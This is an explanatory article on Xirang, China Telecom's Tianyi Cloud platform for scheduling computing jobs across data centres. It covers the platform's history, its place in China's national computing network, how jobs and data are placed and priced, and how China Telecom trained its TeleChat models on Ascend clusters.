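# Xirang (息壤), Tianyi Cloud's compute scheduling platform

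## What is Xirang, and why was it built?

Xirang (息壤) is a software platform that links computing centres with different owners, locations and chips, and assigns computing jobs to them. Tianyi Cloud, the cloud-computing company of the state-owned telecoms operator China Telecom, develops and runs it. The company launched Xirang in May 2022 as a scheduler and later added tools for training AI models and offering them to users. Over the same years, the Chinese government has been joining the country's computing centres into a national network. Xirang and that network are separate and have different owners, though company material often presents them together.

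The central government owns China Telecom, along with the two other big operators, China Mobile and China Unicom. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that gave Tianyi Cloud an award in 2025, dates Tianyi Cloud's founding to 1 July 2021. The cloud business is older than the company. In its launch announcement for Xirang, Tianyi Cloud (2022) looked back on ten years of work. The company's English names include CTYun, eCloud, China Telecom Cloud and, in a company release carried by PR Newswire (2023), "eSurfing Cloud". Nearly everything public about Xirang comes from China Telecom and Tianyi Cloud, from media that carry their material, or from state bodies with a stake in the project.

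Xirang is named after a soil in Chinese myth that grows by itself without end. In the *Classic of Mountains and Seas*, the hero Gun steals it from the supreme god to dam the great flood. Tianyi Cloud did not explain the name when it launched the product, but the allusion to a supply that never runs out is clear.

### Demand in the east, power in the west

Chinese officials speak of computing power (*suanli*, 算力), the capacity of machines to calculate, much as they speak of water or electricity. They divide it into general computing on ordinary processors, supercomputing for scientific work, and "intelligent computing", which means AI work on accelerators. Accelerators are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascends. The usual unit for intelligent computing is the EFLOPS, a billion billion operations a second. A figure in EFLOPS means little unless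 one knows the numerical precision of those operations.

Yan Zhiyong, who led the Xirang team, explained the platform's purpose in January 2023 during a Taobao shopping livestream promoting state companies' products. According to Tianyi Cloud's transcript (2023), he said that eastern China has the customers but is short of energy, while the west has too little business but plenty of energy, much of it clean, and good conditions for cooling large data centres. The remedy is to send heavy jobs, such as AI training, physical simulation or film rendering, to the west and keep jobs that need a quick response in the east.

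Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) describes two places that suit data centres for different reasons. Lichuan, a mountain city in Hubei province, has few universities or research institutes, but its cool climate and hydropower made it a good site for an AI computing centre. Langfang has 36 data centres because it is about an hour's drive from Beijing, where some users need their results in real time.

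Tianyi Cloud's *息壤,让全网算力随愿可得* (2024), an essay on the company's website, identifies two barriers besides distance. Capacity is divided among telecoms operators, cloud companies, data-centre landlords and equipment makers, so a customer who wants to use several of them must deal with each. The machines also contain Chinese and foreign chips of many designs. Software written for one accelerator generally needs adapting before it runs well on another, which is why Chinese sources have a term for this mixture, heterogeneous computing power. Hu Jianfeng, Xirang's product director, described the result at a Nanjing conference in August 2024. According to Tianyi Cloud (2024), he said China had the world's second-largest stock of computing power, but it was scattered, fragmented and unevenly used.

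Yan compared Xirang to a power grid. A factory on the grid can plug in and pay the bill instead of buying its own generator, or renting one at a power station and laying a line to it. He said Xirang would do the same for computing by automatically choosing the data centre and the network route.

He also explained where the comparison with electricity fails. Electricity travels to the factory that uses it, with no further communication between the factory and the power station. Computing power stays where the machines are, so the program and its data have to be sent there. Because this takes time and network capacity, a good schedule often keeps the data and the application together in one centre. Yan called grid-like convenience a long-term task for the whole industry. Two months later, Tianyi Cloud (2023) told customers that Xirang lets them use computing power as conveniently as water and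 electricity, without repeating Yan's caveat.

### The policies behind it

The Chinese government launched "East Data, West Compute" (东数西算) in February 2022. The project names eight hub regions for large data centres and aims to process eastern data in the energy-rich west. Xirang appeared three months later, and a Tianyi Cloud post of June 2022 mentions the project among the forces turning computing infrastructure into networks. The technical idea was older. *Survey of computing power network* (Zhao, Lei and Wei, 2022) dates the first international recommendation on computing power networks to September 2021, when China Telecom, China Unicom and Huawei led it through the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union.

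In 2023 the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued guidance on extending the project and building a "national integrated computing power network". The guidance called for service platforms that combine general, intelligent and supercomputing capacity, and for automation of supply, scheduling, use and settlement. Xirang had already been public for more than seven months when 2023 began, so it could not have resulted from this guidance, although Tianyi Cloud's 2024 essay presents it as the natural product. The guidance did give Xirang a larger market and a more ambitious purpose.

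The industry ministry's plan of 2025, *算力互联互通行动计划* (an action plan for the interconnection of computing power), is the most concrete of these documents. Its subject is "public" computing power, meaning capacity on offer to outside users, and it has two deadlines:

- By 2026 there should be a fairly complete set of standards, identifiers and rules, together with national, regional and industry platforms. The leading computing companies should have connected their public capacity, and scheduling should work across owners, chip designs and regions.
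- By 2028 standardised interconnection should basically cover the country's public computing power, and a "computing power internet" should gradually take shape, in which users can find capacity in real time and obtain it on demand.

Under the plan, each pool of machines gets an identifier that records its owner, industry, location, type and specification, so that any platform can look it up, much as a domain name lets any browser find a website. The ministry also wants common interfaces, so that a job can move from one provider to another, and rules for measuring and pricing what the user receives. Without these, a scheduler can reach only the providers its operator has made private arrangements with.

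Political support for the project grew in 2026. In its March work report, the government promised to strengthen national monitoring and scheduling of computing power, as quoted in China.com's *中国电子云CECSTACK全面升级 筑牢安全智算底座* (2026). In September, China Telecom's general manager, Liu Guiqing, said the central leadership had included the computing network in "six networks" to be given priority in planning and construction, according to Eastmoney's *中国电信总经理刘桂清：国云强基 智惠启新* (2026).

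### From distribution network to AI platform

Tianyi Cloud released Xirang on 17 May 2022, World Telecommunication Day, as one of seven products at an online event for version 4.0 of its cloud. Version 4.0, first presented in November 2021, was a "distributed" cloud, meaning the same system ran in central data centres, at edge sites close to users and on customers' own premises. Xirang was its "computing power distribution network platform", which managed and scheduled edge, central and third-party capacity together. Tianyi Cloud therefore intended from launch to include machines it does not own, although the announcement did not include the number of outside providers.

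In those early weeks, Yan used a more modest comparison than the power grid. He told a conference in June 2022 that customers would find computing power as easy to use as a content delivery network (CDN), which keeps copies of web pages and videos on servers near the people who request them. By early 2023 he was a deputy head of Tianyi Cloud's "intelligent edge" division. His comparison and his job both suggest that Xirang grew out of the business of spreading ordinary online services over many small sites, and that AI training came later.

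The "distribution network" label remained in use through 2023, while the range of machines Xirang covered widened. In March Xirang was in the first group of platforms to pass a scheduling technology assessment by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry that writes standards and certifies products against them. By August Tianyi Cloud (2023) was describing Xirang as a single system for general, intelligent and supercomputing capacity. It also listed Xirang's honours, including a place among the state-asset regulator's "ten super projects" of 2022. The ten were selected through online votes and judges' recommendations, so the honour is better evidence of official favour than of performance. Tools for building AI models were still a separate product, WisHub, which the company released in November 2023.

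Xirang's scope grew in 2024. An upgrade in May added connectors that let outside providers join their machines to Tianyi Cloud's. By August the company was calling Xirang an "integrated intelligent computing platform", a name that covered training and running models as well as scheduling. On 3 December, at a conference in Guangzhou, Tianyi Cloud's chairman Hu Zhiqiang said Xirang had completed its change from a scheduling platform to one that combined scheduling, faster computation, and model training and inference (the running of a finished model). According to Tianyi Cloud's report of the event (2024), the platform was in commercial use at scale.

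"Triless" followed on 30 April 2025, at a conference in Fuzhou. The word refers to three things users should not have to care about: which hardware runs the job, which software framework does the model's calculations, and which development tools the work began in. The Fujian newspaper Haixia Dushi Bao reported the design in *数智国云 共谱新篇* (2025), along with a speech by China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, who called Xirang the group's "first technology". Tianyi Cloud's engineers still have to adapt the platform to each type of chip. By July 2026 they had done so for 12 Chinese accelerators, according to China.com's *算力调度、智能传输、星辰大模型* (2026), an admiring report on China Telecom's stand at an AI fair.

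In July 2026, Ke said the company was speeding up a further upgrade. Ziniu News's *中国电信柯瑞文：星辰共生 智惠伙伴* (2026) lists the problems he said it was working on, including mixed training, in which different kinds of chip work on the same model at once. This is harder than what Triless promised. Users can avoid choosing a chip even if each job runs on only one type, but mixed training has to make different chips keep pace within one job.

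In the first week of December 2026, Tianyi Cloud presented an upgraded Xirang in Guangzhou as part of "smart cloud cities", a package of AI services that China Telecom operates locally for a city. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *中国电信2026数智科技生态大会圆满举办*, report that Xirang supplies the computing power, while a second platform, TokenHub, supplies the models as a token service, charging by the amount of text processed. They call Xirang a "computing power interconnection and scheduling platform", which is close to its original role. In July, Ke had spoken of the "Xirang intelligent computing platform". China Telecom therefore uses the name both for everything from scheduling to model training and for the scheduler alone.

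### Xirang and the national network

Xirang has more than one installation, and Hu Jianfeng described three uses in 2024. Tianyi Cloud runs its own public service, which supplements the company's capacity with that of partners. It also supplies platforms for whole sectors, such as one that manages and schedules the AI computing of several central state enterprises, and installs Xirang for cities that want to pool the machines in their territory.

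By December 2024 the company had built city networks for Shenzhen, Beijing, Shanghai and Suzhou, among others. According to the July 2026 account in China.com, Xirang is installed in 21 provinces and cities and at 12 central state enterprises, including the oil companies Sinopec and CNOOC. Tianyi Cloud therefore supplies software as well as selling computing time. A city that runs its own copy does not have to share its machines with Tianyi Cloud's other customers, so the installations do not necessarily form a single pool of computing power.

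Much of the confusion about Xirang's national role goes back to June 2023, when two platforms with similar descriptions appeared within three weeks. On 5 June, CAICT and China Telecom, Tianyi Cloud's parent company, unveiled the National Integrated Computing Power and Network Scheduling Platform, the first of its kind to cover the whole country. Liao (2023), in *CAICT, China Telecom Unveil Country's First National Computing Power Scheduling Platform*, reported that it linked Tianyi Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, so Tianyi Cloud was one of the suppliers on a platform its parent had co-founded. An engineer from China Telecom's Shanghai branch described a scheduling engine for pools from different vendors. This sounds much like Xirang, but Liao's report does not mention Xirang, and the resemblance is not enough to establish that they are the same.

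The other platform, in Beijing, is explicitly linked to Xirang. At a conference on 21 June, the organisers presented the second phase of a "verification platform", a test bed for moving work between providers, chip types and regions. In its June 2023 report, Tianyi Cloud named Xirang as the test bed's supporting platform and described itself as the designer, a core builder, a supplier of capacity and a contributor to the standards. It also took part in the first scheduling trial, where it demonstrated training an AI model in a western centre on data from the east. The trial shows that the connection worked at least once, on a system the company had largely built itself. Two months later, Tianyi Cloud was calling the test bed the country's first verification platform for interconnection, which is easy to confuse with the national scheduler of 5 June.

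Since then the state has backed a broader system. In August 2025 ten provincial-level regions, including Shanghai, Jiangsu and Xinjiang, connected their local platforms to a national computing power platform. Zhu (2025), in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*, writes that central and local governments, state enterprises and private capital created the national platform together, and that its stated aim is to be neutral between buyers and sellers. More than 100 providers had joined by the end of July 2025. The operators hoped to connect 20 regions by the end of 2025 and all 31 by 2028. A telecoms company that owned such a platform could hardly promise its competitors the same neutrality.

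Those competitors are building schedulers too. In May 2026, China Mobile's chairman, Chen Zhongyue, promised unified management and intelligent scheduling of many kinds of computing power, according to Huanqiu's *夯实算力底座拓展智能应用 2026移动云大会助力AI产业高质量发展* (2026). China Unicom, which worked on the 2021 standard with China Telecom, is a third operator that sells both network and cloud services. China Electronics Cloud, from another state-owned group, released its own scheduling platform in May 2026 and claimed that it supports the widest range of GPUs in the industry. Besides these company systems, there are the national supercomputing internet, which joins supercomputing centres, and the China Compute Network, a research-led project.

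The industry ministry's 2025 plan lists the supercomputing internet, the China Compute Network, and local and company scheduling platforms as existing systems that should be upgraded to common standards. Xirang is one of the company platforms. It is one supplier to the national network, contributing machines from China Telecom and its partners, and some of the network's local and sectoral parts may also run on its software.

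That second role could become the bigger one. The ministry's system has regional and industry "nodes" between the national platform and the individual computing centres, and local bodies apply to host them. In June 2026, Xirang was supporting the applications of 14 regional and 48 industry nodes, according to China.com's *中国电信亮相MWC26上海* (2026), a promotional piece on China Telecom's appearance at a Shanghai trade fair. Seventeen regional nodes had won approval by September, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), a report from the annual computing power conference in Langfang. The report does not break the 17 down by software, so Xirang's share is unknown.

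The network had made more progress in monitoring computing power than in moving jobs between different owners' machines. The ministry announced at Langfang that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide, and that more than 70 dedicated transmission channels linked the hubs with key regions. By October, Xinhua reported, the China computing power platform listed over 2,000 computing products and had connected more than 300 large models. Monitoring lets officials see where capacity is and how busy it is, but it does not place a customer's job on another owner's machines, which the 2025 plan aimed to have working by the end of 2026. The ministry's chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, still listed building interconnection nodes among the next steps. CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, said that policy attention had shifted from building facilities to whether anyone can find, schedule and use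 the computing power in them.

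## How does Xirang match a job to computing power?

Xirang's scheduler works as a broker. A customer describes a job, and the platform searches its connected centres, proposes suitable machines and starts the job there. The academic paper *Intelligence-Endogenous Management Platform for Computing and Network Convergence* (2023) uses the term "sky computing" for this kind of arrangement, in which a go-between helps each customer pick a suitable cloud for a workload. Tianyi Cloud sells the scheduler as one of three Xirang products, alongside model-building tools and a service that speeds up computation. It recommends the scheduler to customers who have firm requirements on region, accelerator type or cost and need to find a supplier somewhere in the country.

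### Three layers

In its product documentation, Tianyi Cloud divides the scheduler into three layers. The infrastructure layer consists of the machines and the networks between them, including machines that belong to other companies. Above it, the orchestration layer identifies and measures that capacity, monitors its condition and decides where a job should go. Customers use the service layer to buy computing, storage and network capacity together. They can use this same layer to run an online shop, a language model or a weather simulation.

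Once a site is chosen, software must still assign the job to particular chips there. Tianyi Cloud lists scheduling inside clusters among Xirang's abilities, but another product can do this part. China Telecom's researchers moved the training of their TeleChat language models to Tianyi Cloud's flagship centre in Shanghai. According to their *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), the jobs there went through a platform based on MindCluster, Huawei's software for managing Ascend clusters.

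### From connection to bill

Engineers have to connect a centre's machines to Xirang before it can offer them. Centres run many different cloud systems, and some run none, so Tianyi Cloud uses plug-ins as adapters to connect them all through a standard procedure. A "computing power gateway" then provides a secure network path to the outside machines, links them with other pools and lets several customers share them.

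To be found through the national network, each pool also needs the identifier that the ministry's 2025 plan calls for. *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), CAICT's report on AI computing services, calls this identifier the C-URL and proposes that it also record the machines' condition and the network path to them. *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, the official construction plan for the network's nodes, provides separate systems for identifying, connecting, selecting and monitoring capacity, and Xirang follows much the same sequence.

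The computing power of different chips is hard to compare. CAICT suggests the card-hour, an hour's use of one accelerator, as a common unit for trade. But cards differ greatly. On Tianyi Cloud's price list, an hour on an Nvidia A100 costs 11.34 yuan and an hour on the smaller A10 costs 3.33 yuan. Peak operations per second are also an unreliable measure, because a model may run near the peak on one chip and far below it on another. Tianyi Cloud says it has built a system that measures different chips on one scale. It has not published the formula, so outsiders cannot check whether two cards that Xirang rates as equal would finish a job in the same time.

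The scheduler must also know which machines are free and how busy the network is. Tianyi Cloud says Xirang monitors both in real time but does not say how often it measures them. A test of a different system suggests how much fresh data can help. In *Research on dynamic latency-aware scheduling for wide-area distributed computing* (2026), Lin, Deng, Shen and colleagues, from China Unicom and CAICT, measured delay on the backbone network every 30 seconds and combined this with fault detection and automatic migration. Response delay fell by 42.3% compared with using the sites in turn, and by 28.7% compared with a fixed choice based on geography. The second comparison is more informative because using sites in turn ignores distance.

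To start a training job, the customer fills in an online form. The main fields are the class of model (such as computer vision), the size of the training data in gigabytes, the number of machines, the dataset to attach, and a software image (a ready-made package of the programs the job needs). Xirang then recommends hardware, and the customer can choose different hardware from the list.

For what Tianyi Cloud calls "compute-network tasks", the customer also chooses a policy. The user guide lists best overall, performance, cost, lowest delay and carbon. The results include similar offers as well as exact matches. The "best overall" policy has to weigh price against time and carbon, but the company has not published the weights. In 2023 Tianyi Cloud described its policies as plug-ins with adjustable parameters, so two installations of Xirang could rank the same sites differently.

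Next the data has to reach the chosen site. Tianyi Cloud's slogan is that data moves with the computing (数随算走), but according to its instructions, the customer sets up the transfer as a separate task. The customer selects a source dataset in one pool and a target in another, filters the files by name or date, and chooses a policy such as cost first (the default) or speed first. The instructions describe a free public test limited to one task and 2,000 MB per user, which is far too little for training a large model.

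The cost of a job depends on whose machines it uses, because each provider has its own prices. The documentation gives prices only for Tianyi Cloud's own service for researchers. Training jobs there are pay-as-you-go and billed by the hour. Customers can also rent development machines by the month. An A100 costs 5,520 yuan a month, which is cheaper than the hourly rate after about 487 hours, or 20 days of continuous use. Storage costs extra, as does a line on the company's private compute network, which is a separate product priced by contract.

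Tianyi Cloud (2025) promises in its service agreement that the scheduler will be available for at least 99.0% of each month, which allows about seven hours of interruption. Interruptions of less than a minute and failures of networks and equipment that do not belong to Tianyi Cloud are not counted. The second exclusion is large because the platform sells time on other owners' machines. A customer whose job stops because a partner's centre has failed may have no claim under the agreement.

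### Scheduling modes and the "16 algorithms"

Tianyi Cloud distinguishes three modes of scheduling, which Hu Jianfeng presented in his 2024 talk in Nanjing:

- **Orchestration scheduling** allots machines and network capacity together, so that free accelerators behind a congested link do not look like a bargain.
- **Business scheduling** looks after an application as a whole and aims for the best performance, quality or cost. Tianyi Cloud added in September 2024 that a large language model helps with the choice of machines, and that the system recovers from faults and balances the load automatically.
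- **Job scheduling** arranges individual tasks and mixes online work, which needs an immediate answer, with offline work, which can wait.

A company with a chatbot might use all three types of scheduling. Orchestration scheduling would find the machines and the network link, business scheduling would keep the chatbot running as demand changed, and job scheduling would run retraining overnight on idle machines. Tianyi Cloud's descriptions are short and overlap, so the types may be less distinct in practice.

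*Survey on Wise Scheduling in Computing Power Network* (Li, Li, Wang and Jiang, 2024) explains why matching jobs to computing power is hard. The number of possible placements is enormous and changes with conditions, constraints leave only scattered groups of workable solutions, and goals such as cost and speed conflict. A scheduler's quality therefore depends heavily on its algorithms, but these are the part of Xirang with the least public information.

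Version 2.0 has not changed that. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) states that 16 algorithms schedule computing power, networks and models together, and that the platform supports "more than 20 types of heterogeneous chips". It names neither the algorithms nor the chips. The chip count may include ordinary processors, so it is not comparable with the 12 Chinese accelerators in the July account of Triless. "Supports" could mean that Xirang can rent out a machine containing the chip, or that common AI models run well on it.

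In its 2024 essay, the company says that a single cluster schedules more than 2,000 instances a second and that a policy change takes effect across the network within milliseconds. The essay omits the test conditions, and both figures concern how fast Xirang allocates machines, not how well it chooses them. CAICT's certificates do not show how well it chooses them either. CAICT's March 2023 assessment covered basic functions, control and forwarding, management of computing power, and security. Two more in August covered scheduling as a service and a platform's scheduling of its own resources. Tianyi Cloud announced the passes without giving any measured results.

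A buyer would want to know how Xirang's choices compare with a simpler scheduler's on the same jobs, and how many jobs run on another owner's machines. Neither the filing nor the product documentation gives these figures.

### A worked example

The sites, prices and links in this example are illustrative. A customer in Shanghai has 50 TB of data and needs 64 accelerators for 24 hours. Three sites have enough free capacity.

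| Site | Chip | Price per accelerator-hour | Link | Time to move the data | Rent for 24 hours | Rent if the accelerators also wait for the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby | Nvidia | 12 yuan | 100 Gbit/s | 1.1 hours | 18,432 yuan | 19,285 yuan |
| Gansu | Nvidia | 9 yuan | 10 Gbit/s | 11.1 hours | 13,824 yuan | 20,224 yuan |
| Ningxia | Huawei Ascend | 7 yuan | 100 Gbit/s | 1.1 hours | 10,752 yuan | 11,250 yuan |

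A 10 Gbit/s link carries 10 billion bits a second, so moving 50 terabytes (400 trillion bits) takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. At 100 Gbit/s it takes about 1.1 hours. Both figures optimistically assume that the customer has the whole link and that it runs at full speed.

Ningxia is by far the cheapest site if the customer's program runs on Ascend chips. If it runs only on Nvidia chips, an engineer has to adapt it first. Using Ningxia instead of the nearby site saves about 8,000 yuan a run, and a few days of the engineer's time could easily cost that much. If the customer repeats the job every week, the adaptation might soon pay for itself.

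Of the two Nvidia sites, Gansu is cheaper if the customer can send the data before renting the accelerators. If the customer has to reserve them during the transfer, Gansu is more expensive. Either way, the job finishes ten hours later in Gansu. The transfer happens only once, so for jobs that need more than about 29 hours of computing, Gansu is cheaper even if the customer pays for the accelerators during the transfer. Over ten days of computing, it saves about 40,000 yuan.

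Good scheduling would therefore require knowing how long the job will run, but running time is not among the main fields on Xirang's training form. Storage matters less here, because 50 TB costs between 25 and 85 yuan an hour at Tianyi Cloud's listed prices. The customer would also have to arrange the transfer outside the public test of data movement, since 50 TB is 25,000 times the test's limit.

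### Placing a job and splitting a job

In the example, one site takes the whole job and the data crosses the long-distance link once. Splitting a single training run between two sites is far more demanding. Usually, each group of accelerators uses its own share of the data to calculate gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters. The groups must then combine their gradients before the next step.

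A model with 100 billion parameters has 200 GB of gradients, at two bytes per parameter. Each exchange of these gradients over a 100 Gbit/s link takes 16 seconds, so 250 exchanges take as long as sending the entire 50 TB dataset. A long training run has many thousands of steps. If each step needed ten seconds of calculation and the exchange could not overlap with it, the accelerators would be idle for more than 60% of the run.

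Developers may still want to train across data centres because, as *CrossPipe* (2025) notes, they often cannot get a large block of GPUs in one region. The paper's analysis found pipeline parallelism the most feasible way to do this. This method splits the model into consecutive groups of layers, and each site passes its intermediate results to the next, so the sites do not have to exchange all the gradients. However, a site may sit idle until its neighbour's results arrive.

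*GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) tested a way to reduce that idle time on Huawei Ascend equipment, which makes the test relevant to Chinese centres. The experiment connected several data centres by an optical network that loses no packets, and scheduled calculation and communication to overlap. The share of time spent idle fell by up to about 79%. Total training time must have fallen by less, and the result depends on a better network than an ordinary leased line.

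Reinforcement learning is easier to split between data centres. One set of GPUs, the trainers, updates the model. Another set runs the model to produce attempts for the trainers to learn from, and mainly needs up-to-date copies of it. *TensorHub* (2026) reports a test with the two sets in different data centres. When every copy of the model fetched its weights over the long-distance link, each GPU waited 7.8 seconds. With the new method, only the first copy, on two GPUs, used that link, and it waited 2.5 seconds. The other copies got the weights from machines in their own data centre. Xirang took no part in either experiment, but both suggest that splitting works best when the software is designed to send little data over the long-distance link.

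China Telecom is also working on the links between data centres. According to CAICT, the company and Huawei ran a training test over about 100 km using RDMA, a technique that lets one computer read another's memory without going through the operating system, and reduced the delay to 1.1 milliseconds. Light in glass fibre needs about one millisecond to travel 100 km and back, so if the figure is for a round trip, the delay is already close to the physical minimum. A round trip over a distance of 2,000 km takes at least 20 milliseconds. The test therefore supports linking centres around one city more than linking Shanghai to Gansu. CAICT gives no figure for training speed.

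In its interim results, China Telecom also reports a trial, on its working network, of optical equipment that switches wavelengths in 50 milliseconds. This sets up a route faster but does not shorten it. Hollow-core fibre, which the company has used on some routes, reduces the delay because light travels faster in air than in glass. The time taken to send gradients depends mostly on bandwidth, so a link with ten times the bandwidth would cut the 16 seconds to 1.6.

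### Different chips, different software

Programs for Nvidia's accelerators rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Huawei's counterpart is CANN, and code written for CUDA does not run on it unchanged. In Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, Anton Shilov argues that this makes it impossible to merge Nvidia-based and Huawei-based centres into one seamless cloud, and that the industry ministry may have to offer customers a choice of hardware instead. Xirang's training form already does something like this, since it recommends a machine but lets the customer change it. CAICT, which supports the national project, acknowledges that companies moving a model between different makers' chips often face heavy costs for rewriting and adapting code.

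The usual solution is to put a layer of software between the program and the chip. A developer who uses a framework such as PyTorch describes the calculation in general terms, and the chip maker supplies the software that runs it on the chip. Xirang's ready-made images include PyTorch, TensorFlow and Huawei's MindSpore, and Triless extends the same idea. This works best for standard models. Routines written directly in CUDA have to be replaced, and the result checked for speed and accuracy. CAICT describes OGPU, a more ambitious common layer that would be compatible with CUDA and other systems, as work in progress.

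### Jobs that can travel

A scheduler can also avoid many of these difficulties by sending the west only heavy jobs that can wait, as Yan proposed. A few dozen milliseconds of delay make no difference to a job that runs for hours or days. Cloud gaming, by contrast, can tolerate only about 20 milliseconds, according to CAICT. That is also the government's target for the network between east and west, and many western centres miss it, according to Tom's Hardware.

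The Shenzhen city platform, whose architecture diagram Tianyi Cloud supplied to CAICT, draws on more than 130 resource pools across the country and weighs location, network needs, specifications, performance and cost. A start-up from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's incubator used it to train a large model on machines in Guizhou, roughly 800 km away. CAICT counts this as a success but does not say how large the model was, how long the data took to move or how much the start-up saved.

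## How is Xirang used to train and run large models?

Once the scheduler has sent a job to a data centre, customers use other parts of Xirang to train or run large models there. The main one, which Tianyi Cloud calls its one-stop platform, has tools for preparing data and for training, evaluating and deploying models. It is probably WisHub under a new name, because the internet address of Xirang's hosted models still contained "wishub" in early 2025. Customers who have their own training software can rent accelerators through a separate product.

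Customers of the training platform can pay as they go, reserve part of a shared cluster, or rent their own cluster, for which Tianyi Cloud recommends at least eight machines. Its guide lists Nvidia's H800 as the hardware. Many customers do not train a model from scratch. In December 2024, Tianyi Cloud gave the example of a hospital research institute that used Xirang to adapt an existing model for clinical decisions.

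### Clusters of 10,000 accelerators

The largest models need thousands of accelerators in one place, which Chinese companies call a "ten-thousand-card" (万卡) cluster. Construction of a liquid-cooled cluster with Chinese chips began in January 2024, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *China's first domestic liquid-cooled 10,000-card computing power cluster started construction* (2024).

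By mid-2025 China Telecom had clusters of 10,000 accelerators in the region around Beijing and in the Yangtze River Delta, which includes Shanghai. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) also mentions "hyper-node" clusters near Hong Kong, which link many accelerators so closely that they work like one large machine. A year later, China Telecom said it had four clusters of 10,000 "GPUs", a term it uses loosely, since its Shanghai centre has Huawei's Ascend NPUs.

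A larger cluster, with 18,432 NPUs, belongs to a competitor, China Mobile. *Cloud-based intelligent computing center ten-thousand card cluster innovation and practice* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), written by employees of China Mobile companies, describes how they built it. They spread traffic over the network links with an error of less than 10%. All-Reduce, the operation that combines the accelerators' results, ran at more than 35 GB a second. A better storage protocol halved the time needed to restore a model after an interruption. These figures show what a Chinese operator can achieve with domestic chips, but Xirang has no stated role in the project.

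### Training China Telecom's own models

China Telecom's AI institute, TeleAI, develops a family of language models called Xingchen in Chinese and TeleChat in English. It trained the first TeleChat on 640 Nvidia A100s. For TeleChat2, it moved to Tianyi Cloud's Shanghai centre and used up to about 8,000 Ascend NPUs. It trained the largest version, which has 115 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

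The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* measures efficiency as the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that went into the model's own calculations. Efficiency was 36.3% on 512 NPUs and 34.1% on 6,144, a relative drop of only about 6% on a cluster twelve times as large. In the larger setup, each copy of the model occupied 64 NPUs, and 96 copies worked on different data at the same time.

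By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which comes to nearly 7 trillion trillion operations for this model. Machines with a combined peak of one EFLOPS, running at 34% efficiency, would need about 235 days to complete them.

In 2024 China Telecom announced that it had also trained an unnamed model with a trillion parameters. It said it had used "tens of thousands" of Chinese chips for the two models, according to Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips*. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 8,000 NPUs in the technical report, though a loose translation of "ten-thousand-card" may explain the difference.

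A later trillion-parameter model is better documented. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1,119 billion parameters that TeleAI and Huawei trained on 8,192 Ascend devices. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* identifies the chip as the Ascend 910B. The model is a "mixture of experts". Each expert layer has 384 specialised blocks, and the model uses eight of them for each token, plus one that it uses for every token. It has almost ten times as many parameters as TeleChat2 but needs less calculation per token, because TeleChat2 uses all of its 115 billion parameters for every token, while the newer model's published dimensions imply that it uses roughly 40 billion.

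Liu and colleagues report the gains from individual improvements, but not overall efficiency or the amount of training data. The largest gain came from a change to the chips' firmware. To save power, an Ascend chip lowers its clock speed when its operations are very short. Mixture-of-experts training involves many short operations, so the chips slowed down during training. Adjusting the threshold for this slowdown raised training speed by 25–30% on 4,096 devices. Better routing of messages between machines added about 15% in another test. The team also wrote a program that works out how to divide a model among the chips, which cut the time needed from seven days to half a day.

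China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab has since moved to the newer Ascend 910C. *TeleChat to Xing4* (November 2026) describes a model with 285 billion parameters, of which it uses 17 billion per token. The lab trained it on 8,192 cards and was already training trillion-parameter models in the same series. Among other improvements, the lab kept background programs off the CPU cores that feed work to the accelerators, which raised training speed by 1–2% on 512 cards and by 5–10% on 8,192. The gain was larger on the big cluster because a delay on one machine can hold up many others.

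Xirang's contribution to any of this is difficult to determine. In December 2024, Tianyi Cloud said its own acceleration technology, training framework and recovery functions had supported the trillion-parameter Xingchen model. But the three technical reports name Huawei's MindSpore as the training framework and do not include Xirang in their descriptions of the training systems. The MindCluster-based platform that assigned the TeleChat2 jobs may have been part of what Tianyi Cloud sells as Xirang, but the efficiency gains with published measurements came from the chips, MindSpore and the model teams' engineering.

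### Recovering from failures

When thousands of machines work on one job, some of them will fail. TeleAI recorded 184 hardware failures during the training of TeleChat2. Of these, 36 were in optical modules, which connect the machines to the fibre network, and 33 were in the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory. The core hardware ran for an average of four days between failures.

To limit the damage, the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else needed to continue. If a machine fails, the platform has to find it, exclude it from the job, start the work on another machine and load the last checkpoint. Tianyi Cloud says its platform does this automatically for five kinds of fault:

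- a broken network link
- a machine that stops responding
- a machine that shuts down or restarts
- an accelerator that drops out
- a failure while the software is writing a checkpoint, in which case the platform goes back to the previous complete one.

For some faults in a single NPU, the platform first tries to recover the chip and restart only the affected process, which is faster than moving the work to another machine.

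Tianyi Cloud says that on a cluster of 10,000 Chinese accelerators, detecting a fault takes one minute, locating it takes five minutes and resuming training takes 15 minutes. The company's test instructions use the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, with settings for 256 copies of the model on 36 accelerators each, or 9,216 accelerators in all.

Tianyi Cloud says the industry average is one failure every two days per run. At that rate, if the software saves a checkpoint every hour, each failure destroys an average of half an hour of work. The total loss, including restart time, is about 1.6% of the cluster's time with a 15-minute restart and about 7.3% with a three-hour restart. The company claims that Xirang shortened recovery from hours to minutes, which would matter a great deal if it did so for most failures.

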